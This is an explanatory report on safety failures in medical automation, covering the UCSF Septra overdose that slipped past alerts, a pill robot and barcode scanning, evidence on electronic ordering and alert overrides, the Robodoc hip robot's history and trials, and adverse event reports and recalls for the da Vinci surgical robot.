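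The order was for 160 mg per kilogram and each tablet contained 160 mg, so the number of tablets equalled the boy's weight in kilograms. The same slip would have led to an order for ten tablets for a 10 kg toddler and sixty for a 60 kg teenager.

Human-factors engineers call this a mode error, because the same keystrokes mean different things depending on a setting that the user may not notice. Wachter regards the slip as ordinary. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports from one of his talks that a handwritten order would have given the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. The doctor would have had no reason to write a unit. The main danger of paper orders is that a pharmacist misreads the handwriting, but this seldom turns an order for one tablet into an order for 38½.

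### How the order got past each check

The first check was an alert on the doctor's screen, which the doctor dismissed. The order then went to a pharmacist, because UCSF does not let any medication order go directly from a doctor to a nurse. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of a chapter from Wachter's book, explains that teaching hospitals generally have this rule because their patients take many drugs that may interact. The pharmacist also got an alert and dismissed it.

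Neither of them was unusually careless. In a 2015 Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*, Wachter describes the pharmacist sharing a room the size of a Winnebago with three colleagues while alerts came up on one drug after another. According to Seegert, the software could not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones, so an order for 32 times the recommended dose did not stand out from a slight departure from the guidelines. UCSF's staff had learned to ignore alerts because there were so many, much as Therac-25 operators had learned to ignore unexplained error codes. The staff also saw what they expected to see, because the number 160 was correct and only the unit beside it was wrong.

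These two alerts were the only automatic checks that could have compared the dose with a medical standard, since the later checks compared the tablets with the order.

The order went next to a pill-packaging robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot took tablets from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packages and bound the packages together on plastic rings. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist's explanation that pharmacists no longer checked the robot's work because it was so accurate. The robot packed exactly the 38½ tablets ordered, which filled about half a dozen rings, and a technician then only had to sort them into the right bin.

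Before the robot arrived, a technician would have poured the tablets from a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. He cannot prove this, but it seems likely, because someone counting out 38 tablets for one patient's evening dose has time to wonder why. Counting by hand had served as a check on the dose, though probably nobody had thought of it as one, and the hospital lost it when it automated the counting.

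The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was too busy. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. Wachter adds that she did not want to look foolish and knew a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order. She also had a scanner that she believed would show for certain whether the dose was right.

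A barcode scan at the bedside checks whether the drug and amount match the order, so it is good at catching a nurse who has picked up the wrong package. When the nurse in this case scanned the first tablet, the system indicated that the order called for 38 more. Wachter says that at this stage the barcode's job is "to defend the order", which he had not realised until he analysed the case. The nurse took the scan as independent confirmation of the dose, but the system had only repeated the dose in the order.

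She unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and the boy swallowed them. Later he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt "numb all over". He then had a grand mal seizure (a convulsion with loss of consciousness). He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

Wachter counts five or six opportunities to catch the error and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up. This comparison can make a series of checks look safer than it is, because the checks may not be independent. At UCSF, the robot and the scanner treated the order as correct, and the nurse trusted it partly because it had already passed other people and the scanner. If five independent checks each miss one error in ten, all five will miss only one error in 100,000. If only the two alerts can catch a wrong dose, the same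 assumptions give one missed error in 100. Even that is optimistic, because users had learned from the software to click past its alerts.

The hospital did not fire anybody. It decided to discuss the case openly because staff elsewhere were seeing similar errors as they adopted similar systems, and Seegert reports that it changed its record software and internal procedures. Wachter also wants a "stop the line" culture, in which any staff member can halt a treatment that looks wrong without being punished. That would have helped the nurse, who had doubts but did not voice them, but it would have done little for the doctor or the pharmacist, who as far as anyone knows had no doubts.

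### Whether computerised ordering makes patients safer

Despite this case, Wachter believes computers have made hospital care safer, and says he would not go to a hospital without electronic ordering and barcodes. He also defends the speed at which American hospitals adopted them. By his estimate, about 10% of hospitals and doctors' offices were fundamentally digital in 2008 and more than 70% by 2015, after the federal government offered $30 billion in incentives. Other industries took ten or twenty years to make the same change, which gave early users time to find many of the problems before most people had the technology. Hospitals had less time. Wachter argues that clumsy systems improve only once people buy them and complain. This is probably true, but it means that some patients are exposed to the faults of the early versions.

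Research on order-entry systems, the software in which doctors type prescriptions and other instructions, broadly supports him on the number of errors. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (2020) calls the overall reduction "uncontroversial". Typed orders are legible, and the software can guide doctors towards a suitable drug and record what was ordered. But the article also notes that new kinds of error have appeared, and that some hospitals saw more of the most serious ones.

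In 2005, Koppel and colleagues had described medication errors of this new kind, which an order-entry system made easier to commit. Later studies found more. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (2020), a systematic review, lists duplicate orders, infusions that doctors ordered without a rate or a fluid to dilute the drug, and a prescription for the wrong patient after someone typed in a date of birth.

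One study in that review is closely relevant to the Septra case. In *Medication errors*, Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005) followed a 22-bed intensive care unit in London as it moved from handwritten to computerised prescribing. The unit's pharmacist recorded errors in one sampling period 28 weeks before the change and in four more at 2, 10, 25 and 37 weeks after it. According to the review, overdose errors increased with computerised prescribing and could have caused serious injury or death. The London system had no decision support, so it did not warn doctors about doses. The study is therefore evidence about electronic ordering without dosing checks, and a system with good checks might do better.

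A count of errors does not show how severe they are. A hospital that eliminates twenty illegible vitamin prescriptions and introduces one 39-fold overdose has nineteen fewer errors, but its patients may not be safer.

Deaths are a better measure of serious harm, but studies of them disagree. Han and colleagues reported in 2005 that more children died after one hospital installed an order-entry system, while researchers at other hospitals found the opposite. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review from 2024, attributes a rise in deaths at one specialist hospital partly to a false sense of security that automation created. Comparing death rates before and after an installation cannot establish such a cause, because the patients, staff and treatments may also have changed. The conflicting results suggest that the effect of an order-entry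 system on mortality varies, and depends largely on how a hospital sets it up and reorganises work around it.

It is also hard to say what share of medication errors computers cause. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thinks this is too low, because if a doctor ignores an important alert after dismissing 57 others that day, the person filing the report may blame the doctor. A study of children's medication reports by Ratwani, described in the trade magazine Contemporary Pediatrics, used a broader test and found that usability problems with the records software contributed to 36% of them. The most common errors were wrong doses, usually overdoses. The two percentages do not contradict each other, because they come from different patients and different definitions. A hospital that wants to know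 how much harm its software does should probably look for usability problems that contribute to errors, as Ratwani's study did.

Similar errors have continued. Gupta (2026), a physician at Johns Hopkins, recounts that a two-year-old died in 2024 after a hospital missed a decimal point in a dose of potassium phosphate. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a January 2026 survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent wrote that the standard screen let doctors prescribe dangerously high doses for newborns, and another described a mix-up between milligrams and millilitres. The survey shows that some hospital systems still lack a basic check on dose size, but it cannot show how common such incidents are because it collected only those that doctors remembered.

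### Dosing support and the alerts people ignore

Software that advises on doses can prevent errors like the one at UCSF, but not reliably. When an American hospital introduced dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs, the share of prescriptions at the recommended daily dose rose from 19% to 29%, and tenfold dosing errors fell from 5% to 3%, according to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (2020). Such software can also fail to recognise an error. *Improving the Quality of Hospital Antibiotic Use* (2020) cites a study by Chaparro and colleagues that found that between 2008 and 2010 the average children's order-entry system identified 62% of errors and the average adult system 44.3%.

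Doctors and pharmacists override most of the warnings they get. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that clinicians were overriding alerts as often as they had a decade earlier, despite international efforts to improve them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals, where 5.1 million prescriptions produced 4.4 million alerts. Clinicians overrode 95% of them and gave no reason for more than a third of the alerts. The inpatient wards had 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, which would take 54 minutes to review at ten seconds each.

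If 95% of alerts are irrelevant, clinicians could be right to override 95% of them, as long as they still pick out the few that matter. The Saudi study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its researchers examined a sample of 307 alerts and judged that clinicians most often went wrong in overriding warnings about drug allergies, which can lead to anaphylactic shock.

Even a correct alert may fail to prevent harm. The malpractice insurer CRICO describes such a case in *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011). A woman moved to a rehabilitation facility with a tenfold error in her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, and the order there was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist entered the order and received a warning that it exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy was to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling.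 A nurse gave the drug as ordered, and the patient died.

Designers have tried making dangerous orders harder to confirm. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* (2011) describes a paediatric ordering system that compares each dose with the permitted range for that drug. A doctor who enters a value outside the range must retype it before the order can go ahead. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor may have a good reason to exceed the range and still mistype the number. Retyping should catch a typing slip, but it is less certain to catch an error like the one at UCSF, where the doctor believed that 160 was the right number and might well have typed it again.

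Software can also block an order until the doctor has spoken to a pharmacist. This is closer to an interlock because it does not depend on anyone reading a warning, but blocking treatment can also hurt patients. The People's Pharmacy's *Safer prescribing still elusive* describes a study of nearly 2,000 prescribers that tested an alert designed to stop doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic the boy took. In the study, some patients went without medication they needed for up to three days.

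The choice of threshold is therefore important. Children's hospitals treat rare diseases and sometimes need unusual doses, so a hard limit slightly above the normal range would block many legitimate orders. Very few patients can need ten times the normal dose of an antibiotic. A hospital could reserve its hard stop for orders of that size and use a non-interrupting message for smaller departures. The UCSF order, at 32 times the recommended dose per kilogram, would have far exceeded such a limit. The limit would not stop a threefold overdose, so pharmacists would still need to check for those, but with fewer interruptions.

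### Which advice the FDA reviews

Whether anyone outside the hospital examines this kind of software depends partly on an exemption in American law. The FDA issued guidance on the exemption in January 2026, and Agler summarised its conditions that August. Clinical decision support is not a medical device if it meets all four:

- It does not acquire or process medical images or physiological signals.
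- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, which the FDA oversees. According to Agler, software fails if, for example, it gives time-critical advice or its output amounts to a specific diagnosis.

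An alert like those at UCSF would probably be exempt. It uses a typed order and a recorded weight, it is meant for a doctor or a pharmacist, and either of them can check the rule behind it by multiplying two numbers. Yet at UCSF both the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed their alerts. The fourth condition requires that a clinician be able to review the advice, but a pharmacist with many alerts to clear may be able to review any one of them without having time to review them all. The conditions also do not cover whether a warning about a 39-fold overdose looks different from one about a trivial overdose, so hospitals and their software suppliers have to decide that themselves.

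Dosing advice from artificial intelligence fits the exemption less well. A pharmacist can check 5 × 38.6 in a few seconds, but a dose that a model derives from dozens of laboratory results may be harder to verify, and a plausible written explanation may not be the actual basis for the model's answer. Wachter has since discussed, in a conversation published by Stanford Medicine, how difficult it is to keep people engaged when a machine is right most of the time but not always. The nurse in San Francisco was in much the same position, since the scanner she relied on must have been right almost every time she had used it before.

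The exemption no longer applies once the software acts rather than advises. Agler's examples of autonomous devices include insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery, and no clinician approves each dose before the patient receives it.

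## Robodoc: a robot that cut bone by itself in the 1990s

Robodoc, a robot that milled a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip, first operated on people in 1992. It cut the bone by itself, following a fixed program without any machine learning, and was an early example of supervised autonomy. Caetano da Rosa (2007), in *Robodoc*, a history of the machine, estimates that about 10,000 patients in Germany had the operation between 1994 and 2004. German hospitals had stopped using the robot by 2004.

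In April 1985, a researcher named Kwoh used an industrial robot to help with a brain biopsy in Long Beach, California, but that work ended because the robot lacked the necessary safety features. A team under the engineer Russell Taylor began designing Robodoc in 1988 and also built it around an industrial robot, an IBM assembly arm. Its developers tried it on 26 dogs and then on ten patients.

The robot was meant to improve the fit of the implant. Many artificial hips have a metal stem that sits inside the thigh bone without cement, so it stays in place only if bone grows onto it. Surgeons normally shape the cavity for the stem with a hand rasp, which can leave gaps or crack the bone. Robodoc's supporters expected a more exact cavity to help bone grow in faster and make the implant last longer.

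### From the scan to the cut

Caetano da Rosa describes the operation roughly as follows.

1. The surgeon placed metal pins in the patient's thigh bone, and the patient then had a CT scan.
2. At a planning computer called Orthodoc, the surgeon chose an implant and set its position in a three-dimensional image of the bone. The software calculated the shape of the cavity.
3. In the operating room, the surgeon opened the hip by hand and removed the ball at the top of the thigh bone.
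4. The robot used the pins to match the scan to the actual bone.
5. A cutter turning at 70,000 revolutions a minute milled the cavity in about 20 minutes, while a jet of water cooled it. The surgeon followed the progress on a monitor and could stop the robot.
6. The surgeon removed the pins, inserted the implant and closed the wound.

The surgeon also fitted the socket, the other half of the joint, by hand.

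Robodoc therefore made no medical decisions. The surgeon settled everything important before the cutter started, as with the Level 3 robots described earlier, and the robot could not change the plan during the operation. It had a force sensor to catch errors, but it did not adjust its path to what it encountered and, according to Caetano da Rosa, simply milled straight ahead.

### Why bone came before soft tissue

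Matching the scan to the patient is called registration. The scan gives the position of each pin in the coordinates of the image, and the robot needs the same positions in its own coordinates. If **p** is a point in the scan and **q** is the same point as the robot measures it, then for a rigid object

**q** = R**p** + **t**

where R is a rotation and **t** is a shift. Three points that do not lie on one line are enough to work out both. Measurements are never perfect, so the software picks the rotation and shift that bring the points closest together overall.

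A bone keeps its shape, so the rotation and shift calculated from a few pins also hold for every other point in it, including those deep inside. If the bone is also clamped, they stay correct until the cutting is finished. The computer can then treat the thigh bone much like a block of metal in a factory. Soft tissue stretches and slides when an instrument touches it, and each part moves by a different amount, so a scan from the day before soon becomes inaccurate. Robots that operate on soft tissue have to keep measuring it as they work, and the technology for this took decades longer to develop.

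Registration must be accurate even on bone. A one-degree error in the calculated rotation puts a point 150 mm from the centre of rotation about 2.6 mm out of place. A supervisor may not notice the error on a monitor, because the display relies on the same registration as the cutter.

*No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty*, a study of how patients walked afterwards, explains that to keep the bone still, the surgeon had to turn the leg outwards, pull it across the body as far as the hip would go, and fix it in a rigid holder. The study raised the concern that this position might harm the muscles on the side of the hip.

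### More accurate implants and more dislocated hips

The most informative trial took place after thousands of patients had already had the operation. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to Robodoc or to surgery by hand, with the same type of implant, and followed them for two years. Of the 74 patients assigned to the robot, 13 (18%) had their operations finished by hand because the system failed. The main results for the other patients were:

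| Outcome | Robodoc | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average tilt of the stem within the thigh bone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients with a dislocated hip | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| Repeat surgery for repeated dislocation or severe limping | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

As its designers had promised, the robot produced straighter stems and legs more equal in length. Patients in the Robodoc group also scored better on some measures of hip function at six and twelve months, but by two years the groups scored the same. Far more hips dislocated in the Robodoc group.

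The table leaves out the 13 patients whose surgeons finished the operation by hand, which could distort the comparison. But even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 patients assigned to the robot would be 15%, still about four times the rate in the other group.

In every repeat operation, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius. This muscle runs from the pelvis to the bony knob at the top of the thigh bone, close to where the cutter goes in. It keeps the pelvis level when a person walks and helps hold the hip joint together. Honl and colleagues concluded that muscle damage caused the dislocations. This is plausible, but the surgeons could only see the tendons of patients whose hips they reopened, so nobody knows how many of the other patients had the same injury.

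Other studies were more favourable. The walking study compared 25 Robodoc patients with 25 who had conventional surgery and found no significant difference in how far they could move the leg outwards six months later. However, the rate of repeat surgery in the randomised trial might suggest that the robot caused serious muscle damage in 13% of patients. That would be only about three of the 25, and the group's average could easily fail to show it. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review of studies with at least two years of follow-up, describes one by Nishihara and colleagues in which five thigh bones cracked during surgery, all in the group whose surgeons used a hand rasp. In another, Bargar, who had helped to develop Robodoc, found no significant difference in repeat surgery. Robodoc may have prevented one injury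 while causing another, and which effect was larger probably depended on how each hospital opened the hip.

### Ten years in German hospitals

Robodoc reached German patients long before it was on general sale in the United States. The FDA wanted more extensive human studies than the manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, had done. German law did not require clinical trials before a new device went on sale, and a testing company in Cologne certified the robot in 1994. An accident hospital in Frankfurt began using it that year.

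Robodoc cost more than a million marks, about €511,000, and television and newspapers praised it. The Frankfurt hospital stated on its website that there were "no robot-specific complications". About sixty German hospitals bought a Robodoc, and 33 installed CASPAR, a German competitor. Frankfurt alone performed 4,931 Robodoc operations, while most of the other hospitals did fewer than a hundred each, so many supervising surgeons had little practice with the robot.

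Specialists had raised concerns early on. At a meeting of Robodoc users in 1997, the surgeon Michael Nogler spoke about the problems of cutting through the bony knob where the gluteus medius attaches. These warnings had little effect until January 2003, when the magazine Der Spiegel published accounts from injured patients and from eight specialists, seven of whom opposed the method. One patient, Erna-Maria Götz, had chosen Robodoc in 1997 after seeing a television programme about it. The operation left her with wasted muscles, a permanent limp and 80% less ability to walk, and in 2003 she founded a group for others in the same position. Within a year of the article, no Robodoc was running in Germany. In April 2004 the medical advisory service of the German health insurers, which had reviewed 60 publications, called the method experimental at best. It found no proof that Robodoc was better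 than surgery by hand, but it did find some tendency towards more complications.

German patients sued the manufacturer in California in December 2004, arguing that it had used them as test subjects for a device it could not sell in the United States. The court dismissed the case because it belonged in Germany, without considering whether the robot was safe.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on a Robodoc operation in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). The patient, a woman, had the surgery in Frankfurt in September 1995. It took five and a half hours and the implant was placed exactly, but she suffered nerve damage that impaired her leg and foot. The court held that using the robot was not in itself a medical error, but that doctors who offer a new method must tell the patient clearly that it may carry unknown risks. Her doctors had not done so, but she lost the case because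 they had warned her about nerve damage, the risk that came true.

The robot may not have caused her injury. An expert witness explained that a surgeon can overstretch the nerve while fitting the new socket, because there is so little space, and surgeons did that part by hand. A patient hurt in a partly automated operation may find it very hard to prove which part hurt them.

By 2007, according to Caetano da Rosa, no German court had ruled against a hospital over Robodoc. A few hospitals had settled, and about 200 cases were pending. The lawyer for most of the patients told her that the regional court in Frankfurt considered a higher risk unproven because no scientific article had shown one, so each patient had to prove a serious error in their own treatment. This position is surprising because Honl and colleagues had published their trial four years earlier.

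### A robot that resists the surgeon's hand

In another design, which dates from the time of Robodoc's first operations, the surgeon moves the tool and the robot limits where it can go. CNRS Le Journal's *Les robots s'installent au bloc* reports that a researcher in Grenoble co-held a patent on such an instrument in 1992. The most widely used robot of this kind is now Mako, which the American company Stryker makes for hip and knee replacements.

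Mako also starts with a CT scan, a plan and registration. A camera follows trackers fixed to the patient's bones, so the leg can move and doesn't have to be clamped to the robot. The surgeon then holds a saw or cutter mounted on the robot's arm and pushes it through the bone. Many times a second, the computer calculates the tool's position and compares it with the region that the plan allows. The arm moves freely within that region, but its motors push back when the tool reaches the edge.

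In the simplest version of such a boundary, the resistance grows like that of a spring:

force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

If the stiffness were 20 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who pushed the tool 2 mm too far would feel a force of 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4 kg bag, as if the tool had touched a wall. The robot does not advance the tool by itself, so this kind of control is Level 1 on the autonomy scale.

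However, if the plan or the registration is wrong, the wall will be in the wrong place, and the arm will block the surgeon from the correct area and let the tool move outside it.

Surgeons have adopted these robots quickly. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* (August 2026) reports that surgeons use robots in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the United States and 42% in Australia. Even the Frankfurt hospital that led the use of Robodoc invited patients to an information event on robot-assisted knee replacement in June 2026.

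The same announcement gives the results of RACER-Knee, the largest trial of its kind in which neither the patients nor their assessors knew who had had which operation. It compared Mako with conventional instruments in 339 patients at ten British hospitals. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that, to conceal which operation each patient had, the conventional group also had a CT scan, and surgeons made small false incisions where the robot's trackers would have gone.

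The main measure was how aware patients were of the artificial joint in daily life after a year, with higher scores meaning less awareness. The robot group averaged 49.2 and the conventional group 50.2. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 12 points would matter to patients. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from 7.5 points worse with the robot to 4.5 points better, so a 12-point benefit is very unlikely. Pain, walking and serious complications were also similar. Mako was more precise, as legs ended up 2.0° from the planned alignment on average instead of 2.8°, but the operations took ten and a half minutes longer and cost about £950 more. Stryker paid the extra cost of the robotic surgery but had no part in the analysis.

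One year is too short to show whether the implants last longer, and the researchers will follow the patients for ten years. In contrast to RACER-Knee, *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes* (2025), a randomised trial of a different robot, found that patients reported better results with the robot after a year. The two robots may differ, but the second trial's researchers call their results preliminary, and RACER-Knee's careful masking makes its result harder to dismiss.

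The evidence on whether robots reduce hip dislocations is mixed. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a systematic review, cites a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which hospitals readmitted 0.09% of robot patients for dislocation and 0.39% of the others. That is three fewer per thousand, and both rates are far below the 18% in the Robodoc trial. But the patients were not randomly assigned, and hospitals that own robots may differ in other ways. The surgeons who drew up the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* considered similar evidence, and 93% of them agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations.

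### Why automatic cutting lost ground

Little of this evidence suggests that Robodoc cut in the wrong place. In the randomised trial, it positioned implants more accurately than surgeons did. The failures Honl and colleagues recorded were serious for a hospital's schedule, but this was a reasonable way for a robot to fail because the surgeons could still complete the operation by hand.

The surgery around the robot is a better explanation for the injuries. Robodoc needed a larger opening than conventional surgery, a leg clamped in an extreme position and a straight path for a rigid cutter close to an important tendon. We can't tell from the trial which of these caused the damage. A stop control offered little protection because the plan described only the bone, so a surgeon watching the monitor would have seen the robot carry out the plan correctly while the muscle beside the bone was being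 injured.

Yet surgeons might have found a gentler way to use Robodoc if it had helped patients enough to be worth the trouble. After two years, patients were no better off, and Caetano da Rosa notes that showing the implants lasted longer would have taken about 15 years of follow-up, which no manufacturer could afford. RACER-Knee suggests that the problem was not specific to automatic cutting, since the surgeon moved the tool in that trial and the extra precision still made no difference to patients. Edward Davis, one of the trial's leaders, said that surgeons need to understand better what the ideal position for a knee implant is. Until they do, the planned position may be wrong, and a robot that follows the plan more exactly may not help patients.

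The move from Robodoc to Mako is therefore weak evidence that automatic cutting is more dangerous than cutting by a surgeon. With Mako, the surgeon holds the tool again, but the clamp is also gone, and none of these trials compared the two robots directly.

Automatic milling reached the American market in 2008, when the FDA allowed Robodoc's use, according to *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty*. The robot's later owner, THINK Surgical, developed it into TSolution One. But the company's recent clearances are for TMINI, which Innolitics describes as a robotically controlled tool that the surgeon holds. In the device database beudamed, the last entry for TSolution One's knee application is from April 2021, and entries for TMINI begin in 2023. The FDA (2026) cleared the latest version of TMINI on 24 July.

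## Da Vinci: millions of operations with the surgeon at the controls

Da Vinci is a family of teleoperated robots for soft-tissue surgery, made by the Californian company Intuitive. The surgeon controls every movement of the instruments, so when patients are harmed, the cause is usually a surgical complication, a mistake by the team or broken equipment, and rarely an error of machine judgement.

Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 da Vinci operations in 2025, 18% more than the year before, according to Intuitive (2026). Intuitive had 11,710 of the robots installed by 30 June 2026, and it expected the number of operations to grow by 13.5% to 15.5% that year, which would mean about 3.6 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) puts the average for the third quarter at more than 10,000 operations a day.

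Competitors reached the American market late. The FDA authorised Versius, from the British company CMR Surgical, for gallbladder removal in 2024, and cleared Medtronic's Hugo for urological operations in December 2025. In China, Intuitive competes with domestic manufacturers. All of these robots work by teleoperation, so much of what follows probably applies to them too, but da Vinci has by far the longest record.

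### From the surgeon's hands to the instruments

Da Vinci is mostly an alternative to laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which the surgeon holds long instruments that pass through small cuts. The robot's instruments pass through similar cuts but have a wrist that bends inside the body. Current models have four arms, one for the camera and three for instruments, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026).

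The camera is a single rod with two lenses. *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*, which describes an older model, explains that each of the surgeon's eyes sees a separate monitor, creating an impression of depth. The surgeon moves two hand controls below the screen. A computer changes these movements in two ways, then sends matching signals to the instruments.

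It first scales the movement down, by as much as five to one on that model:

instrument movement = hand movement ÷ 5

At a 5:1 scale, moving the hand 10 mm moves the instrument 2 mm. Scaling alone would shrink a half-millimetre tremor to a tenth of a millimetre. The computer also filters out any movement that repeats more than six times a second. Hands tremble roughly 8 to 12 times a second, and surgeons guide a needle much more slowly, so the filter can remove the tremor and keep the intended movement.

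Neither change involves any choice about the operation. If the surgeon steers the instrument towards an artery by mistake, it will go into the artery. This is why such a robot is at Level 0 on the autonomy scale.

Da Vinci's computer checks the equipment continuously. When it detects a fault that it cannot correct, it automatically halts the robot and displays an error code. After a recoverable fault, the team can restart the system and continue. After a non-recoverable one, they have to finish by laparoscopic or open surgery, or postpone the operation. The surgeon can also stop the instruments by lifting their head out of the viewer, or lock the arms with an emergency button.

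### What the reports to the FDA describe

The broadest account of what goes wrong is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25. They searched more than 2.9 million adverse event reports from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their manufacturers. After they removed duplicates, 10,624 reports remained.

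The useful part of such a report is usually free text, so the researchers wrote software that searched it for terms from lists of injuries, operations, instruments and malfunctions. The software also applied grammatical rules, including one for negation, so that a statement that nobody was hurt would not count as an injury. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and found 160 reports that described an injury although the sender had filed them under "malfunction" or "other".

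The senders labeled 144 of the reports as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions. The rest had another label or none. The table below lists the main kinds of failure, and one report can appear in more than one row.

| Failure | Reports | Labelled as injury | Labelled as death | Team switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 (14.7%) | 119 | 1 | 38 |
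| Electrical arcing, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 (10.5%) | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 (10.1%) | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 (5.0%) | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 (2.6%) | 18 | 0 | 145 |

Some instruments use an electric current to cut and seal tissue. If the insulating cover on the tip tears, the current can arc to tissue that the surgeon did not mean to touch. About 17% of arcing reports were labelled as injuries, but the team hardly ever had to abandon the robot. By contrast, 4% of system error reports were labelled as injuries, and 62% ended in a switch to another kind of surgery. This is roughly what one would hope for from a safety stop, which interrupts the operation to avoid a possible injury. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people who filed the reports may have labelled the two kinds of event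 differently.

Only some of the 1,078 reports of "unintended operation" describe movements that the surgeon had not commanded or could not stop. The category also includes instruments that the system did not recognise and instruments that stuck open or closed.

An interruption can also cause harm. In one chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped, as designed, with a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to have the camera operated by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to a combination of the failed part, poor training in how to handle such errors, and possibly the surgeon's decision.

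The researchers also read the reports of 86 deaths up to 2012. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, and gave little or no explanation for the other 27. Most of the patients died after the operation, often from infection or bleeding. By contrast, 254 of the 410 injuries in the same sample (62%) involved a device malfunction.

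From 2007 to 2013, 52.2 deaths were reported per 100,000 robotic heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with 5.7 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons in the first group of specialties also switched to non-robotic surgery three times as often. The difference in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the operations in the first group are more complex and that the surgeons had less practice with the robot. The patients may also have been more ill. The number of operations in this group was estimated by subtracting those in other specialties from the manufacturer's total.

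The difference matters more now because Intuitive is returning to heart surgery. Kelly (2026), in *Intuitive expands push into cardiac market with CE mark*, reports that the company had played down heart surgery for decades because of the limits of its earlier robots. According to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026), the FDA cleared da Vinci 5, the newest model, for certain cardiac procedures in January 2026, including mitral valve repair. European approval followed that September.

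### How far to trust the counts

Adverse event reports are a poor basis for estimating how often problems occur. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the reports by the 1.75 million robotic operations estimated from Intuitive's figures, and got 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations. Hospitals that had published their own records found an average of three per 100, more than six times as many. The gap was larger for complications. Reported injuries and deaths came to 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%.

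Trends are also hard to interpret because reporting changed. Reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations rose tenfold. However, Intuitive changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and concerns raised by newspapers and the FDA in early 2013 probably prompted more people to report. Injuries and deaths stayed roughly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. If that rate is accurate, years of improvements to the robot did little to reduce serious harm, although the equipment may have become safer while surgeons took on harder operations. The reports also cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than the alternatives, because nobody files a comparable report when a surgeon's hand slips in open surgery.

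A later analysis of gynaecological reports from 2010 to 2020, summarised in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, found that most of the malfunctioning instruments were accessories rather than the robot itself. This fits the earlier finding that broken tips and torn covers outnumber system errors.

### Recalls in which nobody got a warning

Recalls show individual faults more clearly, because the manufacturer has usually examined the equipment. In three recent recalls, the equipment had failed or could fail while the people relying on it had no sign of a problem.

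In November 2025 Intuitive told hospitals to stop using certain robots because the screw mechanism that moves the instrument in and out can bend and eventually break. After some screws had failed, Intuitive introduced a test in 2022 to find bent ones early, but because of a software error the test did not show technicians whether an arm had passed. Arms that had failed the test therefore stayed in use. The FDA lists 219 of them, about one in 200 arms installed at the time.

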